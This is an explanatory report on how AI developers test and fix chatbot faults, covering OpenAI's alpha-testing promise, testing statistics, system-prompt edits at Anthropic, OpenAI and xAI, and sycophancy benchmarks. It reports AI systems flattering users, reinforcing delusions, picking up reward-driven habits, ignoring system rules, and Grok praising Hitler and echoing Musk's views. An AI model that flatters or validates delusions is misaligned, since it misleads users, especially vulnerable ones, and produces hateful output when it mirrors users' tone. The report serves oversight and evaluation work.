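The launch was also a modest test of whether a model's personality can block a release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the models as "a new standard for professional work". Altman was more candid in a post quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), writing that OpenAI had more to do on "making the models nice to work with" and would prioritise this in later releases. Most of the feedback Mowshowitz saw was negative, largely because the model, though brilliant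 at hard problems, was poor at working out what people wanted.

Altman's admission fits the promise to tell users about known limitations. But OpenAI launched the model knowing that its manner needed work. That is defensible, because a tiresome model does much less harm than one that congratulates people for throwing away their medication, and users can easily notice the problem.

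## Opt-in alpha testing and other limited releases

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI also said it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase to its testing "in some cases", to get direct feedback from interested users before launching a model. (An alpha is an early test version, usually rougher than a beta.) A few days earlier, in its first post on the flattering update, OpenAI had promised more vaguely to give users more ways to test models before release.

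OpenAI wrote that it would "commit" to blocking launches over bad behaviour, but only that it would "plan on" the alpha phase, which is a weaker promise. It did not specify which launches would have an alpha phase, how many people would take part, what it would ask them, or whether their objections could delay a release, so a handful of alphas in the 19 months since would satisfy the wording.

### Whether the alpha phase ever ran

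There is very little public evidence that OpenAI ran opt-in alpha tests of its chat models. Its *Model Release Notes* list more than a dozen new or updated models between May 2025 and August 2026, and none of the entries mentions one. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes for June to November 2026 mention many betas, but nearly all are for features, such as exchanging text messages with an agent. A health feature launched in July drew on feedback from "early testers", whom OpenAI did not describe.

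OpenAI released two models with something similar to an opt-in phase. *GPT‑5.1* (2025), its November announcement of the model, cites "early testing" without saying who did it. Large organisations and universities could turn on GPT-5.1 during the week before it became their default model. But other paying users began to receive it on the day of the announcement, so anything these organisations reported came too late to affect the launch. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra as a "preview" that subscribers could select for professional work and coding, and left ordinary chat on its existing models. This spared most people the model's awkward manner, but it was still a launch to paying customers.

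OpenAI may also have tested models without announcing it. In the week before GPT-5.1 came out, an unidentified model called Polaris Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a site where enthusiasts try new systems. Fast Company Middle East's *5 things to know about OpenAI’s new GPT-5.1* reports that many people believed it was OpenAI's. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* reports that a list of "Alpha models" briefly appeared in ChatGPT in September 2025, apparently by mistake. OpenAI may have intended the list only for its staff.

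OpenAI had already run alpha tests of individual features before it made the promise. In 2024 it picked some subscribers to try a new voice mode and notified them by email (The Decoder's *OpenAI begins alpha testing new AI voice feature for ChatGPT Plus*). In another alpha, people clicked a "Join alpha" banner to get ChatGPT's menus in their own language (TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT Alpha*). Only the second was open to volunteers, and people testing translated menus have no particular reason to comment on whether the model flatters them.

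OpenAI may have run alphas of its chat models under confidentiality agreements, but the history of GPT-5.3 Instant makes it doubtful that the company used them where they would have helped most. OpenAI launched this model on 3 March 2026 and said that it had improved the tone in response to user feedback. Thirteen days later, it released an update to reduce teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". A few dozen volunteers would probably have complained about such phrases after chatting with the model for an afternoon.

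### Four ways to try a model on a few people

| Method | Who takes part | What the developer learns | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff use | Employees, including specialists in model behaviour | Detailed opinions, including vague unease | Uses and backgrounds that staff do not share |
| A/B test | A small share of ordinary users, who may not know about it | Ratings, choices between answers, patterns of use | Users' reasons, and faults that users enjoy |
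| Opt-in alpha | Volunteers who know they are testing | Explanations, and answers to specific questions | Rare faults, and people who would never volunteer |
| Limited public preview | A larger group with early access | Ratings, complaints, screenshots and press reports | Faults that users do not notice or do not want to publish |

Even a small A/B test of ChatGPT can reach millions of people who haven't agreed to try a new version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so a test on 1% of them would have included five million people. This is a good reason to let staff object before a test begins.

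A/B tests are also better at measuring what people notice immediately. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time at the standard setting because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". Users can easily tell that an answer came sooner, but they would have to check it to find out whether it was worse. The same update accidentally shortened the thinking time at a higher setting, and OpenAI took 25 days to restore it.

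The Bing preview was much better than an A/B test at finding unexpected behaviour. Microsoft had testers in more than 169 countries, and within a week they had found the problems with long conversations. But they did so in public, which badly damaged Microsoft's reputation. An alpha test is less public, which appeals to companies but also makes complaints easier to ignore, as Microsoft had ignored one from its tests in India.

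Volunteers in an alpha can also compare the responses they get, whereas people in an A/B test don't know who else has the new version. Comparing responses would help volunteers recognise flattery. A developer could get some of the benefit of public screenshots, without a public failure, by giving its volunteers a shared forum. It would lose most of that benefit if it made them test alone and not discuss what they found.

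### How many conversations a test needs

If every conversation has the same probability *p* of showing a fault, the chance of at least one example in *n* independent conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, an alpha test with 5,000 conversations has about a 39% chance of encountering it at least once, so the test will probably miss it. If 500 million people then each have one conversation a week, the fault will appear about 50,000 times a week.

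A test that finds no faults still gives an upper limit on how common they are. After a large number *n* of trials with no faults, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true fault rate is below about 3/n, a result they call the rule of three. If the fault rate is *p*, the probability of finding no faults in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

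| Conversations without a fault | Upper limit on the fault rate | Weekly faults at that rate, in 500 million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1.5 million |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,667 | 300,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 300 |

Only something as large as an A/B test could produce enough conversations for the last row. Five million conversations are too many for people to read, so the developer would need automated graders designed to detect problems it had already thought of. With 5,000 conversations, people can read them all and may notice a problem nobody expected.

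Both formulas assume that the conversations are independent, which they are not if the fault depends on the user. Suppose it appears only with one kind of person, who makes up 1 in 1,000 users. If 5,000 different people have one conversation each, the test will almost certainly include at least one of them. If 100 enthusiasts have 50 each, the total is the same, but the chance is only about 10%. For faults like this, a developer should recruit more people rather than ask the same people to chat more.

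A developer can also learn more from each conversation by giving the model a volunteer's question many times, as Jones and colleagues did with test queries. This could reveal a fault even if the volunteer happened to get a good answer. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can partly correct for the difference between testers' questions and real ones, but not for changes in use over time. ChatGPT's use did change, as people began to ask it for deeply personal advice more often.

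### What the developer asks

The arithmetic above also assumes that someone reports the fault when it appears. If testers report only a share *r* of the faults they meet, the developer's chance of hearing about at least one falls to

1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ.

If a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a test of 5,000 conversations has a 39% chance of producing at least one report if testers report every fault, but only a 5% chance if they report one in ten.

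The flattery of April 2025 was common, so a larger sample would not have helped. If it appeared in a fifth of conversations, a test with 5,000 conversations would have contained about 1,000 examples. But if everyone enjoyed the praise, *r* would have been zero and OpenAI would have received no complaints. The people in the A/B test did see the flattery, and on the whole they liked it. Testing ten times as many people would only have let OpenAI measure more precisely how much they liked it.

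The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, not whether the answers were good. Georgetown Law reports that Joanne Jang, the company's head of model behaviour, later said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. An alpha test that collected only the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have had the same problem.

Volunteers can also help a developer detect flattery, even if they all enjoy it. The developer could ask each volunteer to submit a business plan twice, once as their own and once as a rival's, and report whether the model's assessment changed. It could also ask whether the model had disagreed with them at any point that week.

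Asking questions that are too narrow can waste a group of willing testers. Chico State's *ChatGPT Edu Feature Tester* describes how volunteers try new ChatGPT features before the rest of the campus. They help IT staff judge whether a feature is usable and its documentation is clear, though feedback is optional. These questions suit a university preparing to answer support requests, but a volunteer could do everything the university asks without considering whether the chatbot agrees with students too readily.

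### How volunteers differ from other users

People who volunteer to test a chatbot probably use it more than average and know more about how it usually responds, so they are good at noticing a change in tone. The users who mocked the April update within hours are the sort of people who might join an alpha test, so an alpha would probably have caught the problem. It would also have supported OpenAI's own testers, because managers can dismiss a few colleagues who feel that something is wrong more easily than several hundred customers who say the same.

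Volunteer testing reveals much less about how a model affects vulnerable people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show possible signs of emotional reliance in a given week. At that rate, a group of 1,000 typical users would include one or two such people on average, and there is a 22% chance it would include none. Someone who depends on the chatbot may also not see its constant agreement as a fault.

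An alpha could also attract too many people who are attached to a model, and their feedback might make the model worse. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI took questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, many users demanded that it keep GPT-4o permanently and unchanged because they found it more empathetic. OpenAI replied that this could carry psychological risks. These users were eager to give direct feedback, which OpenAI had said it wanted from an alpha, but they were defending the model that had become notorious for flattery.

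A user on OpenAI's forum has proposed a "Pioneer Program" in which people would compare answers and report bugs in return for a few days or weeks of a paid plan (*A program where users can earn temporary ChatGPT Plus access*). Such rewards would skew the group of testers further, because they would mostly attract people who already like ChatGPT enough to want more of it.

It would be wrong to recruit someone in crisis to find out whether an unproven model makes the crisis worse. Developers need other methods for vulnerable users, such as the simulated conversations and clinicians' reviews that OpenAI has adopted.

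### The phased release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026 for security reasons rather than to collect opinions. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations through its Daybreak Access programme and said paying ChatGPT users would get it "in the coming days", Axios reported. Astra was rolling out in ChatGPT by 8 September, according to WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026).

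Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated "critical" for its skill at cyberattacks, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI limited the first stage of the release to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), which compared the decision to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. Unlike an alpha test, in which users help the developer find faults in the model, this stage gave some users time to find faults in their own systems before attackers could use the model.

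Five days is a short time to find and repair security weaknesses. A bank might find one in an hour with Astra's help and still need weeks to repair it safely across all its systems. OpenAI also limited the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, even after the wider release, and this restriction probably gave more protection. Who has access to a dangerous capability matters more than how many people do, because one malicious user can do great damage.

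The first stage was poorly suited to finding faults like those of April 2025. Organisations checking their software for weaknesses would learn little about how Astra responds to someone who wants praise for a reckless plan. Even if they had noticed a problem with its personality, OpenAI would have had only a few days to fix it.

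## Editing a chatbot's instructions or repairing its training

A developer that finds a fault a few days before a launch has no time to retrain the model, but it can edit the system prompt. OpenAI edited its chatbot's prompt on a Sunday night in April 2025, the day before it began to roll back an update that had made the chatbot flatter users. Such edits can also cause public failures, as changes to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok did in May and July 2025.

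### Why the system prompt is the quickest place to intervene

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. To change them, a developer has to train the model further and then test it again. The system prompt is text that the model receives with every message, so an engineer's edit to it can affect every user within minutes, and the engineer can undo it just as quickly.

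Editing the instructions doesn't change the model's weights, so habits learned in training can still override the new instruction, as can the rest of the conversation. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models often overlook rules in the system prompt or fail to resolve conflicts between those rules and the user's requests. Training on realistic examples helped considerably, but they concluded that no current technique made models reliable. Newer models still fail to follow rules. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a conversation in which GPT-5.4 was under a rule never to recommend a product that cost more than $50, but recommended $349 headphones eight turns later.

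Other tests are more encouraging. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models kept key facts and instructions over hundreds of turns of noisy conversation. But in these tests the models mostly had to retrieve a known fact, which is easier than noticing that a rule about prices applies to a pair of headphones. Models will therefore probably follow an instruction to avoid a particular word more reliably than an instruction not to flatter people, which takes judgement to apply.

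Rewording a chatbot's general instructions seems to achieve little. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots misuse what they remember about users, compared system prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None consistently reduced the failures, which included sycophancy. The comparison used only 50 samples. It also covered only general-purpose prompts, so an instruction aimed at one fault might do better.

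### How an edit got past Anthropic's tests

Developers often test a prompt edit less thoroughly than a new model. Anthropic tested one for several weeks in the spring of 2026, but the edit still did harm. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool. The instruction limited text between actions to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The evaluations it ran showed no decline, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April.

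Users were already complaining that Claude Code had become worse, partly because of two earlier changes. While investigating, Anthropic's staff removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. They also ran a broader set of evaluations, since the original tests had lasted long enough but covered too little. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

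Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model, and to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable. Prompt edits would then get a review much closer to that of a new model, but would take somewhat longer to release. In an emergency, a developer could make the edit first and run the full tests over the following day.

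### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

Between late 2025 and spring 2026, OpenAI tried to fix one fault both by editing the chatbot's instructions and by repairing its training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the problem to November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers asked them to include those words. They found that since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in metaphors.

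OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. That was understandable, because a rare word can become 175% more common and still be rare, and the company has not published absolute rates. But with GPT-5.4, a few months later, both staff and users noticed many more creatures. OpenAI investigated again and found most of them in conversations where the user had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, that makes goblins about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere:

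(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

Nerdy's system prompt asked for "playful use of language", which partly explained the metaphors. But mentions of goblins were becoming more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected its training as well. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. It found that one reward signal, designed to encourage Nerdy's playful style, had unintentionally favoured goblins too. In 76.2% of the datasets, the signal tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

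OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training the words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. A habit that reinforcement learning rewards in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI had also reused its models' answers as examples for further training, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

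A simple model shows how reused answers can make a habit grow. Suppose a share *s* of the next model's examples comes from the current model, and people, who use the word at a rate *h*, write the rest. If the reward multiplies the current model's rate *g* by *k*, and the next model copies the rate in its examples, then

next rate = s × k × g + (1 − s) × h.

In a hypothetical case, people use the word in 1 answer in 10,000, and the first model starts at the same rate. If half the examples come from the model (*s* = 0.5) and the reward triples its rate (*k* = 3), the next three models use the word in 2, 3.5 and 5.75 answers per 10,000. The rate keeps growing because *s* × *k* is greater than 1. If the developer then removes the reward, *k* falls to 1 and the next two models drop to about 3.4 and 2.2. The habit takes several generations to fade unless the developer also filters the word out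 of the reused answers.

The habit took time to reach ordinary users. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality but fell by 3% under the default one. These figures are hard to reconcile with the parallel increase that OpenAI saw in training, unless OpenAI was tracking a different training run. The habit had clearly spread by GPT-5.5, which mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

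### OpenAI's repairs and the tools it gained

| Measure | What it affects | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | The setting with two-thirds of the goblins | Symptom patch |
| Removing the reward signal that favoured creature words | Training of later models | Repair of the cause |
| Filtering creature words out of the training data | Training of later models | Repair of the cause |
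| Adding an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex | Answers in Codex | Symptom patch |

Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers as soon as OpenAI retired Nerdy. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the two repairs came too late for that model. When staff began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins, and OpenAI added the instruction as a stopgap.

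According to an anonymous repost at diyhaven858.wasmer.app, the instruction forbade talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. This exception makes it less restrictive than Google's block on the gorilla label, since a user who asks about goblins should still get an answer. Because the fault was harmless, OpenAI could let Codex users remove the instruction, and it published a command for doing so.

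OpenAI had posted Codex's system prompt online, and outsiders soon found a line about goblins in it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI. He reasoned on 28 April that the model must mention goblins a lot without that line, since developers usually keep such prompts short. OpenAI published its explanation the next day. The attention may have hastened it, but OpenAI had already retired the nerdy personality in March.

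OpenAI says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing a model's behaviour and fixing problems at their root. It describes three methods:

- comparing how a reward signal scores answers to the same task with and without a suspected habit
- tracking how often the habit appears during training, with and without a particular prompt
- searching the training data for the habit and for others like it

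These methods could help with more serious faults. If researchers looked for undeserved praise instead of goblins, the first method would show whether a reward signal favoured flattery, much as Shapira and colleagues did with existing reward models. Detecting flattery needs a grader, though, whereas a simple search can find the word "goblin". In both cases, somebody has to suspect the habit first.

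OpenAI does not say that a model must pass such an audit before release. In November 2025 it had a measurement and a colleague's suspicion, but apparently no rule for how large an increase staff should investigate. It lost about four months, long enough to start training another model on the same kind of data. The explanation appeared too early to report whether the repairs worked in the next model.

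### What xAI promised in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began adding comments about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies on X, even when users had asked about unrelated subjects such as business software. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's review of prompt edits.

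The May incident was the second of its kind that year. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that xAI also blamed a February prompt change on one employee, who had previously worked at OpenAI. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in a since-deleted post that an employee had pushed a prompt change they thought would help "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". If one person could still bypass the review in May, xAI had not fixed that weakness after February.

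xAI now promised three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to keep employees from changing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Of the three, only the review could stop a bad edit before users saw its effects.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that Anthropic and xAI were publishing the system prompts for their main chatbots, while OpenAI, Google and Meta were not.

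### Whether the controls covered the failure in July

Less than eight weeks after these promises, Grok was praising Hitler. According to xAI, as quoted by Engadget, an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly restored instructions that the company had stopped using. Staff tested the effects of individual lines and blamed three, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. Grok therefore joined in when a thread contained hate speech. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had also copied its users' tone, but Grok was following an instruction to do so.

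| Promise in May | Whether it covered the failure in July |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the system prompts | No. At least one of the blamed lines had never appeared in the published prompts |
| Review every edit to the prompt | Apparently not. The instructions came back through an update to other code |
| Monitor answers around the clock | Yes, but the update was live for 16 hours |

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison looked for the line about political correctness in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison recommended having it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Without that, outsiders could read the prompts xAI had chosen to post but could not know whether Grok was using them.

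It is less clear what happened to the review. In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote to members of Congress that an "unintended update" to code connecting Grok to X had activated the old instructions. If so, nobody edited the prompt, and a rule requiring employees to get approval before editing it would not have applied. Lim also said xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update, Jewish Insider reported. Either xAI skipped those evaluations for this update, or the update passed them and Grok still praised Hitler within a day.

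Another group of lawmakers had asked directly about the promise. Their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025) asked which checks xAI had introduced since May and whether its tests before the July update had shown any warning signs. Lim's letter answered different lawmakers, and Jewish Insider's account of it does not mention whether the May controls were in force.

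The monitoring did apply, since xAI said it saw the replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. But the 16 hours that began at 11 pm ended at 3 pm the next day, so xAI took at least three hours to switch the bot off after seeing the replies. A team that works around the clock could have paused the replies first and then looked for the lines that caused them.

A better control would check the complete text that the model receives, whatever code assembled it. Before an update goes live, software could compare that text with the last version a reviewer approved and stop the release if they differ. It could also run a few hundred hostile posts through the bot and count the hateful replies. Either check would probably have caught the July update, and both work even when nobody meant to change the prompt.

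xAI's own people also disagreed about where the fault lay. Lim wrote that the underlying model "remained unaffected throughout". A few days after the failure, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that his team had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as News From The States reported. Both may be right. The old instructions set off the replies, but they did not mention Hitler, so the model must have drawn that material from its training or from posts on X. In that case, deleting the instructions removed the trigger and left the tendency in place.

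The July episode soon caused another failure. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, the model searched the web, found jokes about the episode and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said and tried to match it. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's announcement on 15 July that it had changed the prompts to address both problems and posted the details on GitHub. This time xAI kept its promise to publish, although it was again using instructions to suppress the model's behaviour.

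### xAI's practice since then

Lim's letter promised additional testing before releases. That August, xAI's risk management framework (xAI, 2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test that pressures it to lie. Neither condition would have stopped the July update. The framework also lists a test for sycophancy and cites OpenAI's post about its own sycophantic update, so xAI had paid some attention to a competitor's public failure.

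In the same framework, xAI describes Grok's presence on X as a way to find faults, because the public can see and criticise its answers there. This reveals faults quickly, but it makes public exposure a regular part of testing. In July, Grok insulted the same people who found the fault.

xAI seems to have stopped keeping its promise to publish Grok's prompts. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that instructions against misuse, apparently added to Grok's prompt in late August 2025, appeared on GitHub only later. By September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed no change to the published prompts since 18 November 2025, although the company had updated several of its other projects that summer. Grok's instructions are unlikely to have stayed the same for those ten months.

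xAI (2026), the framework that took effect on 30 June, still lists system prompts as a safeguard but does not mention publishing them or reviewing changes to them. It says that xAI may run further evaluations after certain events, such as the release of an updated model or a serious incident. A change to the prompt is not on the list, though it might fall under a general entry for new reasons to doubt that a model's risks are acceptable. xAI may still review every edit internally, but it no longer says so in the document where a reader would expect to find it.

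A strict review of edits would not help if the approved instructions were the problem. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) describes a British court claim over sexualised images that Grok made of real people. The claimant's lawyers allege that the system prompt told the model to "assume good intent" and that there were no restrictions on adult sexual content. If xAI chose that wording, a rule against unauthorised changes would not have prevented it.

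xAI's repair of the image fault was also incomplete. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that around half of the images in a sample of 20,000 that Grok made on X around the new year showed people in minimal clothing. By mid-January the share had fallen below 10%. But Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than the version on X, where the public had been watching.

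## Evidence on whether public exposure improves products

Critics of AI companies expect developers to fix a fault mainly where the public is paying attention, as xAI did with Grok's revealing images. Developers who favour early release say they learn much more from it than how to fix the faults the public notices.

### The arguments about learning in public

Developers argue that some faults appear only when many people use a product, so private testing will never find them all. They say a gradual release limits how many people encounter each fault before the company can react, and that what the company learns makes its later products safer. OpenAI made this argument in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), and Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi made a similar point, saying that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab.

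The first step is clearly right, at least for rare faults. The second is right only if the release is gradual, but the OpenAI update that made its chatbot flatter users reached everyone within two days. The main dispute is over the third step.

Critics think that companies block the specific behaviour that embarrassed them and learn little that helps with other faults. Georgetown Law cites Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo's view that fully solving flattery would require substantial changes to how companies develop models. It also warns that models may become better at flattery, making it harder to detect.

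A middle view is that exposure improves whatever outsiders have named and measured. A published score gives a company's staff a target, and anyone can repeat the test later to see whether they reached it. A screenshot is much less useful for this because it shows that a fault exists but not how common it is. If this view is right, an exposed company should improve more on the published measure than on related faults, and more than companies that nobody named.

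### The audit of face-analysis software

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photo of their face. *Gender Shades*, an audit that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in February 2018, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. It used 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin type. All three products misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

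*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
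| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Their largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results in the first audit. Google had stopped its photo app from using the label "gorilla", but a face-analysis product can't improve its score by dropping the label "woman", so these improvements were real changes in accuracy.

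The first audit did not include Amazon or Kairos, so how much they improved is unknown. If Amazon's error rate had started at 50%, it would have improved by about as much as Microsoft's. Such a high starting rate seems unlikely, since both companies' rates in August 2018 were within the range where the named companies had started. The comparison also covers only five companies. If naming had no effect and the companies ranked in random order, the three named companies would still take the top three places one time in ten.

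The named companies also knew which test they had failed. They could have collected similar photos or tuned their software until it did well on the test photos. Those photos were clear portraits of politicians, so software that did well on them may still do poorly on a dim phone picture. The scores also don't show what happened inside the companies. IBM would get the same score whether it had bought more varied training photos once or had started testing every future product on darker-skinned women.

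The result fits the middle view well. Amazon and Kairos could read about the first audit, but their products were still doing badly seven months later. Apple, by contrast, seems to have copied Google's workaround for the gorilla label without a scandal of its own. Perhaps companies are more willing to copy a simple block than a difficult repair.

The longer-term effects are less clear. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) wrote that they still struggled to understand the real-world impact of such audits. Microsoft, which had the best score in the re-audit, announced in June 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed gender.

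### Whether ChatGPT became less flattering

Flattery is the best chatbot fault for studying whether public exposure improves products, because OpenAI's failure in April 2025 was famous and many researchers have since measured flattery in chatbots. They can't test the update OpenAI withdrew, so they compare newer models with other versions of GPT-4o, which were also too flattering, but less so than the withdrawn update.

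*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in October 2025. The study used 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, UFOs and delusions of grandeur. Another language model played the user for 20 turns, while research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded every reply. They marked each instance of flattery or overt praise and rated its strength from 1 to 3.

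In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) cite average sycophancy scores in the ChatGPT app of 1.66 points per turn for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. This 53% drop is somewhat less than the 69% or more that OpenAI reported from live use. GPT-5 also reinforced delusions less, but it still flattered the user almost once per turn, more often than it pushed back. In one conversation, the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then in hospital while still typing, and GPT-5 played along.

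This study is small, with 56 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used more realistic material in *DelusionEval*. They selected 589 stretches of up to about 20 messages from the chat histories of 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They then had a different model reply to each user message, and an automated grader checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or attributing great significance to the user's ideas.

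| Share of replies with the behaviour | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | About 21% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Delusional content | 32.3% | 50.3% | 15.6% |

GPT-4 Turbo is the oldest of the three models, and GPT-5.4 came out almost a year after the sycophancy scandal. On this test, OpenAI undid the rise in sycophancy that came with GPT-4o but did not reduce it below GPT-4 Turbo's level. It made much more progress on the dangerous behaviours. When a user expressed thoughts of suicide or violence, GPT-4 Turbo discouraged them in 13.2% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 63.2%. GPT-5.4 helped with harm in fewer than 1% of replies, compared with 6.7% for GPT-4o.

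These figures probably exaggerate GPT-4o's faults a little. GPT-4o had written most of the replies in the histories, so it was continuing in its own style when the researchers tested it again. They had also picked the histories because something had gone wrong in them. Neither problem explains why GPT-5.4 improved so much more on self-harm than on flattery. A likelier explanation is that OpenAI worked harder on self-harm, having faced a lawsuit over it and written detailed tests for it with clinicians.

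Long conversations are still a weakness for chatbots. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the start of a conversation history, the rate of failure to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

### Whether rival chatbots improved too

If the industry learns from one company's failure, other developers' models should also have become less flattering after April 2025. Early results varied widely. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports August 2025 scores on a test similar to the one Kirgis and colleagues later adapted. GPT-5 scored 87 for safety. DeepSeek-R1-0528, which a Chinese company released a month after the scandal, scored 22.4 and gave advice such as "Lick a battery".

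OpenAI's o3, released about a week before the flattering update, scored above 86 on the same test. The company could therefore already build a model that did well on it, and GPT-5's good score may come as much from methods OpenAI was already using as from lessons of the scandal.

Sycophancy in Google's models rose and then fell, roughly as it did in OpenAI's. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave eight Gemini models 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or agreement, such as demands for praise and claims based on faulty logic. An automated grader scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic). Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google first released a month before OpenAI's scandal, averaged 1.94. The least sycophantic Gemini 3.0 model, released that November, averaged 1.42.

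Google was right to list reduced sycophancy among Gemini 3's improvements, but the comparison with Gemini 2.5 made Gemini 3 look good. Keough, who worked alone, used a Gemini 3.0 model as the grader, and that model also got the best score. He found no sign that it favoured its own generation and some evidence that it graded that generation slightly more harshly. The human check was weak because the five raters were Keough and people close to him, including three family members.

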